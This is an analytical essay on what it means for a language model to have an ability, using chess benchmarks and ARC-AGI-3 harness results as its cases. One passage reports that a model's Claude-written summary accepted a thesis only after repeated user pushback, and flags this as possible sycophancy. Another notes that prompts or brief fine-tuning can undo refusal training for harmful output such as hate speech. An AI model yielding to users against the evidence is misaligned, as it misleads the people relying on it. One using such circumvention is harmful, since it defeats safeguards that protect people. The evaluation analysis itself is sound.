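Proponents of this view illustrate an ordinary evaluation with a test of whether a man called Kevin can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. We show him vases and compare his verdicts with what we already know about which are genuine. The vases are the queries, and a correct verdict is the success condition. The lighting and the time he has with each vase are background conditions. For a language model, the queries might be pairs of numbers to add, and the background conditions include the wording of the request and the way the software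 picks tokens.

The crudest test would be to show Kevin one vase. Harding and Sharadin think an adequate account of ability has to explain three problems with this test.

1. **Reliability.** Kevin may have guessed right, as a program that printed tokens at random sometimes would.
2. **Competence distinct from performance.** Kevin may have failed because the room was dark. Similarly, models can do better when they reason before answering, or even when the software splits the text into different tokens.
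3. **Non-coincidence.** Kevin may get every vase right because he has seen them all before with their labels on. Or he may be separating worn vases from well-kept ones, in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the worn ones.

The third requirement rules out the definition that Harding and Sharadin think most machine-learning researchers have in mind, that a model can do something if it reliably does so under some background conditions. This definition meets the other two requirements. But suppose we tell a model to print 57 whatever we ask, and then ask for 23 + 34. It will print the right answer every time without doing the addition.

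The language model BERT scored highly on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. In 2019, McCoy and colleagues showed that three shortcuts largely explained its scores, one of which was to accept any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When they wrote examples on which the shortcuts gave the wrong answer, BERT did much worse.

### The definition and the test for trying

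Harding and Sharadin's own definition adds a condition about trying. Where M is a model and φ is something it might do,

A language model M is able to φ if and only if, under some set of background conditions, this conditional holds reliably across queries: if the best explanation of M's output is that it is directed at φ-ing, then M succeeds in φ-ing.

They call the part after "if" trying, and say that their argument doesn't depend on whether the word is apt. Trying in this sense does not require a will or a feeling of effort. Saying that an output is directed at addition explains the output by its goal, just as saying that someone wants tea explains her walk to the kitchen. Such an explanation is good if it lets us predict what would have happened in other circumstances. For example, if she wants tea, we can predict that she would have gone to the garage if the kettle had been there.

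This suggests a behavioural test. An output is directed at φ-ing if it meets two conditions:

1. It changes when we change the input in a way that matters to φ-ing.
2. It stays the same when we change the input in a way that does not matter to φ-ing.

Suppose we ask a model for 23 + 34 and it prints 57. If it is trying to add, its answer should change when we replace 23 with 24, and stay the same when we ask for "the sum of 23 and 34" instead. A model told to print 57 whatever we ask fails the first condition. A model told to print a random number between 50 and 60, which happens to print 57, fails the second, because it will probably print a different number when we reword the question. We can also test the rival explanation that the model is only repeating the number in our instruction. If it is, changing that number should change its answer, and telling it to "say" the number rather than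 "output" it should not.

A model can try to do something and fail. Smith, who forgets to carry, answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. She would answer 27 if the second number were 18, and she would still answer 28 if the question were reworded. She therefore passes the test for trying to add, and her answer counts as a failed attempt. This looks like an advance on purely dispositional accounts of rule-following, which could not count her answer as a failure.

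But the definition depends on the best explanation of the output, and the test is only one way to look for it. "Adding without carrying" predicts Smith's answers perfectly, while "adding" gets many of them wrong. If the best explanation is the one that predicts best, Smith is trying to add without carrying, and succeeding. Harding and Sharadin could reply that a good explanation must also account for what she was taught, or for how she reacts to correction. They do not say how to weigh these against predictive accuracy, so Kripke's problem about systematic error remains.

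### The protocol and a chess example

Harding and Sharadin turn the definition into a procedure:

1. Decide how to test for the ability and generate many queries.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions.
3. Put every query to the model in each set of conditions.
4. Use a test fixed in advance to check whether each output was an attempt, and discard those that were not.
5. If there is a set of conditions in which the model reliably succeeds on the remaining queries, it has the ability. If there is none, it lacks the ability.

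Suppose testers want to know whether a chess model can find the only sound move in a middlegame position (the numbers in this example are invented). They compose 200 new positions, so that the model cannot have memorised them, and use an engine to check that each has exactly one sound move. For each position they also prepare a twin, in which one piece is placed differently and the sound move is different. They test the model under two sets of background conditions, one in which it answers immediately and one in which it reasons first.

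In each set, the testers give the model every position three times: in its original form, with the request reworded, and as its twin, which differs in a way that should change the move. They discard the output if the model gives the same move for the twin, or if the rewording, which should make no difference, changes its move.

| Invented results | Immediate answer | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
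| Positions tested | 200 | 200 |
| Discarded because the move was the same for the twin | 70 | 14 |
| Discarded because the new wording changed the move | 50 | 26 |
| Outputs kept | 80 | 160 |
| Sound moves among those kept | 48 (60%) | 144 (90%) |
| Sound moves among all 200 | 90 (45%) | 154 (77%) |

If the testers have decided that 85 per cent is reliable enough, the model has the ability, because it reaches 90 per cent when it reasons first. Its poor results when it answers immediately do not count against this, any more than Kevin's mistakes in a dark room would. The definition leaves the threshold open. Harding and Sharadin think it depends on the ability, since a model that produced hate speech even once might worry us.

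Chess is harder to test in this way than addition. Changing either number in an addition problem always changes the answer, but moving one pawn may not change the best move, so the testers need a chess engine to identify which changes matter. They also have to avoid positions with several good moves, because a strong player might choose either of two equally good moves on different days, and the protocol would wrongly discard her answers.

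### What the protocol might miss

Discarding positions is the most worrying step, because it can hide failures. A model that made a real attempt in only ten of the 200 positions, and got nine of them right, would also score 90 per cent. For this reason, Harding and Sharadin advise against drawing conclusions about a domain in which the model rarely tries. It would also help to check what the discarded positions have in common. If the model's king is in check in most of them, the testers have not shown that the model can find the right move when in check.

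Some of the discarded outputs may be chess mistakes. Suppose the model outputs the bishop move g2d5, which is illegal because a pawn on f3 blocks it. In the twin position, the pawn is somewhere else and g2d5 is the right move. A model that overlooks the pawn will output g2d5 both times. The protocol counts this unchanged output as a non-attempt and removes it, although overlooking a piece is one of the most common chess mistakes. If all 14 outputs removed for this reason in the second column were such mistakes, the success rate would be 144 out of 174, or 83 per cent, which is below the testers' threshold.

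The best remedy is probably to make several relevant changes to each position. A model that has overlooked the pawn should still choose a different move if the testers remove the bishop, whereas a program that prints g2d5 regardless will not. Harding and Sharadin do not say how many changes an output must respond to, and requiring a response to every change would count every oversight as a non-attempt. The testers should also publish the success rate for all 200 positions, so that readers can see how much the result depends on discarding non-attempts.

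A prompt might also supply the answer. This is a serious risk because the definition requires the model to succeed under only one set of background conditions, and Harding and Sharadin count any function from queries to inputs as a prompting method. One such method would run a chess engine on each position and add "the best move here is …" to the request, so the model would only have to copy the move. Harding and Sharadin reply that a model that merely repeats what is in the prompt is not trying to do the task, so the protocol will discard its outputs.

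That is true only if the testers make the right changes. If they change the position and rerun the engine, the hint changes too, and the model's move changes with it. If they reword the request but keep the same hint, the move stays the same. So a model that always copies the hinted move meets both conditions. To detect the copying, the testers have to change only the position or only the hint. Harding and Sharadin admit that excluding contrived background conditions takes some work, and here the testers have to suspect copying before they know which changes to make.

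Finally, the test cannot distinguish between abilities that would produce the same behaviour in all conditions. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge this, and give the example of real understanding of language and mere sensitivity to which words occur together. Their definition is less limited than the test, because the best explanation of an output might be one that we can find only by looking inside the model. But for practical abilities, they seem to think behaviour is enough. If Kevin used a trick that gave the right verdict on every possible vase, they think it would be fair to say that he could detect forgeries by means of the trick. The same would apply to an engine that looks up its moves in a complete table of endings.

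### Why it is harder to show that an ability is absent

Under the definition, a model has an ability if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds when it tries. Finding one such set is enough to show that the model has the ability, but showing that it lacks the ability would require ruling out every set. Ten wordings of the request, five sampling settings, four ways of displaying the board and a choice between reasoning and not reasoning already give 400 combinations, and the wording alone could vary without end. The last step of the protocol is therefore too strong if it treats failure in the few sets tested as proof that the model lacks the ability. Such failure is inductive evidence, which gets stronger as testers try more conditions that might reasonably have helped.

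Outputs that are not attempts do not add to this evidence. If the golfer spends all day in the clubhouse, that does not refute the claim that he would usually hole a short putt if he tried. Similarly, only a failed attempt can count against the claim that a model would succeed if it tried.

Harding and Sharadin argue that training a model to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for hate speech, mostly changes whether it tries to fulfil them and leaves its ability to do so intact. Carefully chosen prompts can still get a trained model to comply, and a small amount of further training undoes the effect. They also distinguish trying from succeeding when they analyse prompts. Worked examples help partly by getting the model to try the right task, while asking it to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed when it tries.

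Karvonen's chess model may not have been trying to play well. If he was right that it was predicting the moves of weak players, its bad moves were successful attempts at prediction, and they were poor evidence that it could not play better.

Lehrer's objection returns if the training works so well that a model never tries to play chess, whatever anyone types. It may still be true that the model would play well if it tried. Harding and Sharadin accept that if a model never tried to write hate speech, we would want to say that the training had removed the ability. They are not sure that the conditional "if it tried, it would succeed" has a definite truth value in such a case, but if it is true, they can borrow Mandelkern and colleagues' amendment. They suggest that an action is practically available to a model to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that counts as performing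 it. A model with no appreciable chance of producing text that leads to a chess move would then be unable to play.

The amendment does not make it much easier to show that a model lacks an ability, because the likelihood of an output depends on the prompt. A model might have almost no chance of producing a chess move under every prompt anyone has tried, but a good chance under one nobody has thought of.

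### Where the model ends

This view assumes that we know what is trying. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core function, the network that scores the possible next tokens. They treat the software that splits text into tokens, the sampling method, hidden instructions from the developer and filters on the output as background conditions. If a perfect filter blocked every harmful reply, the model would keep its general ability to produce them, but the model and filter together would lack it.

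They regard this boundary as largely a matter of convention. They suggest counting anything that evaluators hold fixed in every evaluation as part of the model, and anything that evaluators vary as part of its surroundings. They add that when the software around a model becomes complicated enough, it may be better to call the result a new model.

Queen, a chess program from Princeton University, is a good test of the rule. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026, *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*) built it by joining a small general-purpose language model to a neural network from the engine Leela Chess Zero. Leela's network plays at a nearly superhuman level on its own but cannot explain anything. They inserted new layers at intervals between the language model's layers, which take Leela's activations as input. They trained the new layers on questions whose answers a program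 could check, such as which pieces stand on a given file or which moves a knight can make. They then trained the combined system to recommend a move and give reasons for it.

Bhaskar and colleagues trained the system on its own improved analyses for seven rounds, then estimated its rating at 2697 from 32 games against engines of known strength. On the same scale, they put the median grandmaster at 2730 and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, at 2071.

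They also built a version without Leela's network, which received the board as a written list of pieces and squares. Its rating was 514. It would be misleading to set this beside 2697, because they tested this version before the seven rounds of self-improvement, when the version with Leela's network was rated 1782. Nobody knows how far the text version would have got with the same further training. And 514 is hardly a measurement, since it is also the rating they give to another model that lost all 32 of its games. The results on 1,000 tactical puzzles are more informative:

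| Version, before the seven rounds | Estimated rating | First moves without a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| With Leela's network and the training questions | 1782 | 73.9% |
| Board as text instead of Leela's network | 514 | 9.7% |
| Leela's network, but no training questions | 514 | 1.3% |

The last row suggests that the language model does more than put Leela's chess into words. With Leela's network in place but no training in how to read it, the system was no better than the text version, so the rest of Queen has to be able to use what the network contributes.

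Bhaskar and colleagues also checked whether Queen simply reports Leela's choice. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, Queen chose a different move from Leela 53.8 per cent of the time. This is some evidence against copying, but an imperfect copyist would also disagree most often where the alternatives are almost as good. Harding and Sharadin's approach suggests a better test, using positions where the best move clearly differs from Leela's. Leela without search must sometimes make real mistakes, and if Queen avoids most of them, it is doing more than reporting Leela's choice.

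Leela's network is part of Queen under the fixed-point rule, because it is present whenever anyone evaluates the finished system. So Queen can play chess, even though one of its parts came from an engine. The version without Leela's network is a different model, so its failure does not count against Queen's ability. Queen's success does not show that the language model inside it could have learned to play this well from text.

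Under this rule, a model that used Stockfish to choose every move would also count as having the ability, provided that nobody ever tested it without Stockfish. This is harmless if we attribute the ability to the model and Stockfish together, but it would be a mistake to credit the language model alone after testing the combination.

### Two harnesses for the same games

OpenAI's Astra models raise the same question about memory. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so a player must work out the controls and the goal by experimenting. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, gives results for two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward the notes it keeps. The adapted harness uses OpenAI features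 that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

ARC Prize's *Results* lists the successor, GPT-6.2, at 100 per cent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes ARC Prize as saying that this score also came from an adapted harness and that the model scored 70.3 per cent with the standard one.

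The technology site TNW ran the headline *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. It pointed out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapted harness beats Astra with maximum effort in the standard one by 34 points. The difference in scores between the two harnesses comes from the harness, since the model is the same, but it does not follow that the ability comes from the harness too.

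A harness can supply an ability. The technology site The Decoder reported that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, used a hand-designed harness to score 97.1 per cent on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game, but scored 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one. The harness presumably contained much of the solution to the familiar game. OpenAI's features preserve what the model itself has worked out and do not contain solutions to any game.

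*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes tests of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in a harness that deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. A chess player who forgot her plans after every move would also play far below her strength, and if her memory returned, we would not say that it was the source of her ability.

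On Harding and Sharadin's account, GPT-6 Astra can solve these games, because it reliably does so under some background conditions and those conditions do not supply the answers. The contrast in TNW's headline is also less clear than it looks. The core function of a language model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so in a game of many turns, something outside it must always store information from earlier turns. The standard harness also does this, though it stores less, so every ARC-AGI-3 score is for a model combined with a harness.

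The lower scores still measure how reliably a model solves the games when all it can keep is its own visible notes, and a model that gets 62.7 per cent with the standard harness is not yet reliable at this. Harding and Sharadin allow for such narrower abilities, which we define by holding some background conditions fixed. This one matters to anyone who plans to use Astra in software like the standard harness. ARC Prize thinks a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, and it now publishes both kinds of score.

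The two harnesses also reflect different ideas of a fair comparison between models. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize defended its standard harness by arguing that comparisons are fair only if no company's model gets special settings. Harding and Sharadin argue that identical conditions can handicap some models more than others, so we should compare each model in the conditions that suit it best. This seems right if we want to know what the models can do. But finding the best conditions takes work, and if a company tries hundreds of settings for its own model and three for a rival's, the difference in scores will partly reflect the unequal search.

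## Whether illegal moves show that a model cannot play chess

The usual evidence that a model cannot play chess is that it attempts illegal moves, but how often it does so depends heavily on the input it is given and the form its answer must take. Kimi K2's forfeits for illegal moves date from August 2025, and the best models now break the rules much less often. They still do so sometimes, and some critics think even a few illegal moves show that a model has not learned the game.

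### How often models break the rules

The newest figures are in ChessBenchLLM's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a table from November 2026. The models play one another and chess programs of known strength. On each turn, a model gets the position in Forsyth-Edwards Notation, a text diagram of the board, the moves so far and its own earlier reasoning. It answers in the plain notation, such as e2e4. If the move is illegal, the model gets one more try, and a second illegal move loses the game. The ratings approximate those of the chess website Lichess. One opponent picks legal moves at random, and ChessBenchLLM fixes its rating at 400, the lowest Lichess gives.

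| Model (reasoning effort) | Rating (95% interval) | Games | Legal at first attempt | Chance of 40 in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 2243 (2038 to 2449) | 13 | 99.8% | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 1996 (1895 to 2096) | 61 | 99.5% | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | 1867 (1637 to 2098) | 11 | 98.2% | 48% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, from 2023 | 1643 (1545 to 1741) | 118 | 99.6% | 85% |
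| GPT-4, from 2023 | 6 (−82 to 95) | 204 | 86.9% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K2 | −138 (−227 to −50) | 289 | 81.5% | 0.03% |

The site does not list GPT-6.2 Astra, and the ratings of Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are based on very few games. The last column is calculated from the one before it.

In these results, the players that break the fewest rules are not always the strongest. The random mover never breaks a rule, and its rating is more than 500 points above Kimi K2's. GPT-5 made no illegal first attempts in 22 games at medium effort, but its rating is only 1085. Fable 5.2 is rated almost 800 points higher than GPT-5, although it breaks a rule about once in 55 moves.

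### From moves to games

Small differences in how often a model makes illegal moves become large over a whole game. If every move has the same chance p of being legal, the chance of n legal moves in a row is pⁿ. A model whose moves are legal 99 per cent of the time therefore makes at least one illegal move in about a third of its 40-move games (0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67), while a model at 99.9 per cent does so in about one game in 25 (0.999⁴⁰ ≈ 0.96).

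The risk is not the same on every move. If Fable 5.2's 11 games lasted 40 moves each, it made about eight illegal attempts in 440 moves. These could have come in eight different games, or all in one game that had become confusing. The formula would be badly wrong in the second case, because ten of the 11 games would have had no illegal attempts.

Retries also affect how many games a model forfeits. If Fable 5.2's second attempts were illegal as rarely as its first, it would forfeit only about 1 per cent of 40-move games. If half of its second attempts were illegal, perhaps because it kept misreading the board, it would forfeit about 30 per cent. We therefore cannot calculate a model's forfeit rate from how often its first attempt is legal.

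The arithmetic also explains how two descriptions of similar play can sound very different. ChessBench is a separate website with its own rules. *ChessBench* (2026), a summary of the site's results written by Anthropic's Claude in July 2026, argues that leading models fail to keep an adequate inner model of the board. The site multiplies the share of legal moves by the share of games with no illegal move, and calls the result coherence. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 0.915. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.810, Claude Fable 5 scored 0.764 and o3 scored 0.716.

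Although o3's coherence score of 0.716 sounds poor, it corresponds to 99.2 per cent of moves being legal if games last 40 moves and the risk of an illegal move is constant. Coherence is then p⁴¹, where p is the probability that a move is legal. ChessBenchLLM gives the same figure for o3, and its figures for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at medium and high effort are within 0.2 percentage points of the calculated values. The match is partly luck, since it depends on the assumed length of a game, but the two sites seem to have observed about the same rate of illegal moves.

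ChessBench and ChessBenchLLM differ widely in their ratings of playing strength. ChessBench rates Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1149, the highest on its list, whereas ChessBenchLLM rates the same model at 2037 or 2178, depending on its reasoning effort. Part of the gap may come from the rating scales. The rest is hard to explain because the summary omits which opponents the models faced, how they received the position and how many retries they had.

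According to the summary, the low ratings are a consequence of the illegal moves. This cannot be the main explanation. Suppose a player would score half the points against an equal opponent but forfeits a share f of the games. By the Elo formula, the forfeits cost

400 × log₁₀((1 + f) / (1 − f)) points.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's coherence implies that at most 19 per cent of its games contained an illegal move. Forfeiting all those games would cost it about 67 points, which would leave it a weak player even if it never broke another rule. GPT-5.4 was more coherent than Gemini 3.1 Pro but had a lower rating.

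### What the format and the list of legal moves change

Kolasani and colleagues' benchmark, LLM CHESS, is a year old, but it is the most informative about the conditions of play because they deliberately varied them. In the standard version, the model plays Black and can give commands to see the board, see the legal moves, or make a move. It never sees the earlier moves. It loses if it goes ten turns of dialogue without moving, or fails three times in one turn to give a valid command or move.

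Kolasani and colleagues first ran over 50 models against an opponent that moved at random, usually for 30 games each. Models without special training in reasoning won 0.7 per cent of their games on average and lost 71.9 per cent through "instruction-following errors", although they could ask for the legal moves at any time. Reasoning models won 45.4 per cent and lost 24.4 per cent through such errors. One of them, o3 at medium effort, won all 30 of its games. Instruction-following errors include repeatedly typing commands the program does not recognise as well as repeatedly attempting illegal moves, so the 71.9 per cent figure is not a rate of illegal moves.

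The best models then played an engine called Dragon. Its weakest level is rated about 250 on Chess.com, and the rating rises by 125 with each level. Kolasani and colleagues estimated a model's rating as the one at which its expected score against these opponents equals its actual score. o3 at low effort had the highest rating, 758, which they describe as only slightly above the Chess.com average.

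They also changed the set-up for two models, again with 30 games against the random mover. A score of 100 means the model won every game, and 50 means it won as many as it lost.

| Set-up | Grok 3 Mini (low) | o4-mini (low) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard version | 61.7 | 73.3 |
| Program always shows the board | 66.7 | 83.3 |
| Program always lists the legal moves | 68.3 | 93.3 |
| Program shows both, and the model only has to move | 71.7 | 96.7 |
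| Board in Forsyth-Edwards Notation | 63.3 | 95.0 |
| No list of legal moves available | 36.7 | 86.7 |
| Earlier moves shown | 75.0 | 76.7 |

Grok 3 Mini seems to have needed the list of legal moves, since its score fell by 25 points without it. o4-mini scored 13 points higher without the list than in the standard version. Thirty games is a small sample, and that gain could easily be chance, but the results don't suggest that o4-mini depended on the list to find legal moves. It did much better when it got the board as a line of code, so much of its trouble in the standard version apparently came from the dialogue or from the way the program drew the board.

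The Claude-written summary relies heavily on a more dramatic result from ChessBench, where giving Claude Opus a list of the legal moves raised the share of its moves that were legal from 8 to 73 per cent. The summary concludes that the model's main weakness is working out which moves are legal, but both numbers are odd. On ChessBenchLLM, every version of Claude Opus makes a legal first attempt at least 85 per cent of the time without a list, so the 8 per cent is unlikely to reflect Claude Opus's chess alone. A model given the list only has to copy a move from it, so the 27 per cent of moves that were still illegal must have another cause, such as the format of its answers.

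There is also a reason to give the summary's conclusions less weight. *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, 2026), the blog post that published the summary, reports that Claude at first disputed the thesis and accepted it only after several rounds of objections. A model that tends to give way to its users might have accepted the thesis even if it were false.

Even a clear improvement with the list of legal moves would be hard to interpret, because the list also reveals where pieces are. If it includes g1f3, there must be a knight on g1, since no other piece can make that move. The improvement could mean that the model had trouble applying the rules or reading the board. Not every model improves much. In another ranking, ChessArena, the reasoning model Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking had a rating of 1830 with the list and 1743 without it, a difference within the margin of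 error.

The format of a test can also exclude a good player. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, released in September 2023, is a completion model, which continues a text instead of replying to messages. Nicholas Carlini wrote a program to connect it to chess software and found that it could beat him, whereas GPT-4 could not finish a game against him without making a few illegal moves. Yet in 2024 Maxim Saplin answered no in *Can LLMs Play Chess?*, reporting that none of 13 chat models had won a game against an opponent that moved at random. When a reader mentioned GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, Saplin replied that his test harness could not run it because it was not a chat model.

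Saplin asked the chat models to list candidate moves and likely replies before each move, but their results did not improve. Training models to reason at length worked much better. In January 2025 he added that OpenAI's o1 models were the first to win meaningful games, and by September he thought GPT-5 could beat an average player on Chess.com. Anyone who had concluded in 2024 that language models could not play chess would have been generalising from chat models that answered quickly in one format.

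### Four kinds of illegal move

An illegal move can come about in several ways, and they are not equally good evidence that a model cannot play.

| What went wrong | Example | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The model lost track of the board | It moves a knight from a square that the knight left three moves ago | Trouble reading or remembering the position |
| It applied the wrong movement rule | It moves a rook diagonally, although it has just listed every piece correctly | It has not learned how the piece moves, or does not use what it learned |
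| It ignored a check | It moves a pawn that was shielding its king from a queen | It knows how the pawn moves but did not check what the move exposes |
| It used the wrong output format | It types e7e8 for a pawn reaching the last row, without naming the piece that the pawn becomes | Little or nothing about chess |

We often can't tell from the move alone which kind of mistake the model made. In his June 2025 essay *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, Marcus describes a game in which ChatGPT moved its queen through a knight. ChatGPT may have failed to track the knight's position, or it may have treated the queen as able to jump. In his other example, o3 captured with a pawn that was shielding its king from the black queen. This mistake is easier to classify, because the move would have been legal if the king had been elsewhere.

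One way to look for the cause of illegal moves is to test the parts of chess skill separately. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) does this with 3,500 questions in five categories.

| Category | Questions | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | 1,100 | List the pieces or the legal moves, find what is giving check, update the position after up to 15 moves |
| Motifs | 600 | Find patterns such as pins and forks |
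| Short Tactics | 900 | Find the first move of a puzzle with one best answer |
| Position Judgment | 500 | Choose from five options how far ahead White is |
| Semantic | 400 | Choose which of four comments fits the position |

GPT-5 with reasoning scored highest, at 79.3 per cent overall. It got 97 per cent of the Structural questions right, but only 40 per cent of the Position Judgment questions, where guessing would give 20 per cent. Without reasoning, its overall score was 44 per cent. The models' lowest average was on Short Tactics, at 17.4 per cent.

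The Structural score is impressive because the marking was so strict that a model listing 29 of a position's 30 legal moves got no credit. The pattern also goes against the Claude-written summary, which says that models judge positions fairly well and mainly lack a grasp of the board. GPT-5 nearly always correctly identified where the pieces were and what they could do, but was poor at judging who stood better. It could still make mistakes more often in a game, where it has to get the position right, check legality and choose a good move all at once.

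Wen and colleagues also examined GPT-5's mistakes. In some it invented pieces or put a knight on the wrong square, and in others it reasoned wrongly about which moves were legal. Sometimes its analysis was sound but it gave a different, worse move as its final answer. It also sometimes said there was no answer when there was one. Kimi K2's notes in the Kaggle tournament suggest that it too got the position wrong, and perhaps that it misjudged which moves were legal.

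To test how much misreading the board mattered, Wen and colleagues added a list of the pieces to every question. Claude 3.5 Haiku's overall score rose from 14.5 to 23.5 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 24.1 to 31 per cent. They conclude that misreading the board is a severe problem. It is certainly a real one, but 100 of the 3,500 questions ask for this list, so up to three points of each gain may have come from copying the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku also still got more than three quarters of the questions wrong, so most of its difficulties must have other causes.

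### Whether a person would do the same

Marcus thinks no experienced human player would ever try to move a queen through a knight. He concludes that ChatGPT can approximate chess but cannot play it reliably, because it never forms a proper model of the board and the rules. The Claude-written summary goes further and says, without citing a study, that anyone who has learned the rules, child or adult, has a coherence of about 1.

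People make illegal moves too. The international chess federation's rules punish a second illegal move with the loss of the game, and ChessBenchLLM took its own rule from this one. Most human illegal moves are presumably of the third kind, such as moving a pinned piece or failing to notice a check. Suppose an amateur made two illegal moves in every thousand, which does not seem implausible. Her rate would be the same as Gemini 4 Carbon's, and by the earlier calculation her coherence would be about 0.92, slightly better than GPT-5.4's.

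No one seems to have published figures on how often people make illegal moves under the conditions that models face. Records of ordinary games are a poor substitute. Chess websites block illegal moves, so their databases do not record the attempts. At a real board, players can see all the pieces and have usually handled them for years.

Defenders of language models often compare them to people playing blindfold chess, who hear the moves and have to keep the position in their heads. Many club players would lose track within twenty moves, and nobody would infer that they cannot play chess. This is a good reply when the model receives only the list of moves, but a weak one for LLM CHESS and ChessBenchLLM, which give the model the current position on every turn. A person who could see the position before each move would not be playing blindfold, though she might find it much harder to read as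 a line of code than on a board.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, give a more general defence. They argue that researchers apply the distinction between competence and performance in only one direction. Researchers look for tricks that would explain a model's success without competence, but seldom for obstacles that would explain its failure despite competence. Millière and Rathkopf call the assumption that failure always shows a lack of competence "auxiliary oversight" and describe three sorts of obstacle.

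A task sometimes requires abilities beyond the one it is meant to test. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested whether models were sensitive to grammar by asking them which of two sentences was better, such as "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". The models often did better when Hu and Frank instead compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences. One could similarly check how much probability a chess model gives to legal moves, regardless of which move it outputs.

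Too little computation before answering can also lead a model to make illegal moves. On ChessBenchLLM, GPT-5's first attempts were legal 91.2 per cent of the time without reasoning and 100 per cent of the time with medium reasoning effort. The rate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 90.1 to 96.2 per cent with high effort.

The last obstacle is interference, in which something a network has memorised disrupts a general method it has learned. Saplin saw a possible case when a model that had reached move 74 could not pick a move from a short list. He suspected that it kept printing a familiar move that looked like one of the rare moves on the list.

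Millière and Rathkopf also warn against comparing people and models under different conditions. Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people were better than models at making verbs agree with distant subjects in complicated sentences. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) adds that we tend to judge other minds by an inflated idea of human competence, excusing our own mistakes as slips while expecting near-perfect scores from a machine.

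I think this defence works against the claim that a single illegal move shows that a model cannot play. People who play well also have a firm grasp of the rules, but this is because of how people learn, and it need not be true of models. For example, a person who cannot count the letters in a short word can probably hardly read, but some language models that miscounted letters could summarise a novel, because they receive words as tokens and not as letters. Fable 5.2 plays well but occasionally makes illegal moves. That would be very strange in a person, and we should not assume that it means the same thing in a model.

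This defence covers only auxiliary demands, and for Millière and Rathkopf a demand is auxiliary only if it is independent of the ability in question. Typing e7e8q instead of e7e8 has nothing to do with chess. Remembering the position without a board is part of blindfold chess but not of ordinary chess. Working out which moves are legal, however, is part of every form of chess. A model that fails at this when it is shown the board, has plenty of time to reason and uses a familiar notation is therefore failing at chess itself.

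### What would separate the two readings

The most useful missing experiment would test people under the same conditions as the models. Adults who learned the rules years ago would see a line of Forsyth-Edwards Notation, a diagram made of letters, and the moves so far. They would type moves such as g1f3 into a program that accepts any input, including illegal moves. They could make notes, since models can write out their reasoning, but they could not use a board. If their first attempt was illegal at most once in a thousand moves, Marcus's side would be right that people who know the rules hardly ever do this, even in awkward conditions. If it was illegal once in a hundred moves, their error rate would be higher than GPT-6 Astra's, and a rate like Astra's could not show that a player has not learned chess.

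The kinds of error matter as well as the rate. People who type moves from a line of code would probably make notation mistakes and overlook checks. If a model with the same error rate mostly moved bishops through pawns, in simple positions it had just described correctly, that would suggest it doesn't fully grasp how bishops move. A defender could reply that the model merely works differently from us. Millière and Rathkopf rightly warn against treating every difference from human thinking as a defect, but the defender's explanation would still need to be tested.

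One could look for an obstacle that might explain an illegal move by giving the model the position from before the move in a new conversation. If it now moves legally, the length of the game or the earlier text probably caused the error. If it makes the same mistake, one could ask it to list the pieces and then say whether the move is legal. A wrong list would suggest that it has trouble reading the board. If the list is right and the model still approves the move, it is misapplying a rule, which no fault of memory or notation would explain.

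It would also help to know whether an opponent can cause the errors. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher, whom Marcus quotes, said that he had forced o3 into illegal moves after four and six moves. This is compatible with o3's 99.2 per cent on ChessBenchLLM, because engines play to win and do not look for positions that confuse a language model. ChessBenchLLM predicts that the models would do worse against people, who are better at finding and exploiting systematic weaknesses. If an ordinary player could reliably make Gemini 4 Carbon break the rules within ten moves, its 99.8 per cent would be a poor guide to how well it can play.

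Some cases are clear enough without these experiments. In its 289 games on ChessBenchLLM, Kimi K2 had the position, a diagram and the full record of moves, yet nearly one in five of its first attempts was illegal. People who know the rules would very likely do much better, however awkward the notation. Kimi K2's illegal moves are therefore good evidence that it cannot play chess, at least without more reasoning than it does by default. Gemini 4 Carbon makes one illegal attempt in 500 moves, which is hardly any evidence that it cannot play.

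## Whether being able to state the rules is part of knowing how to play

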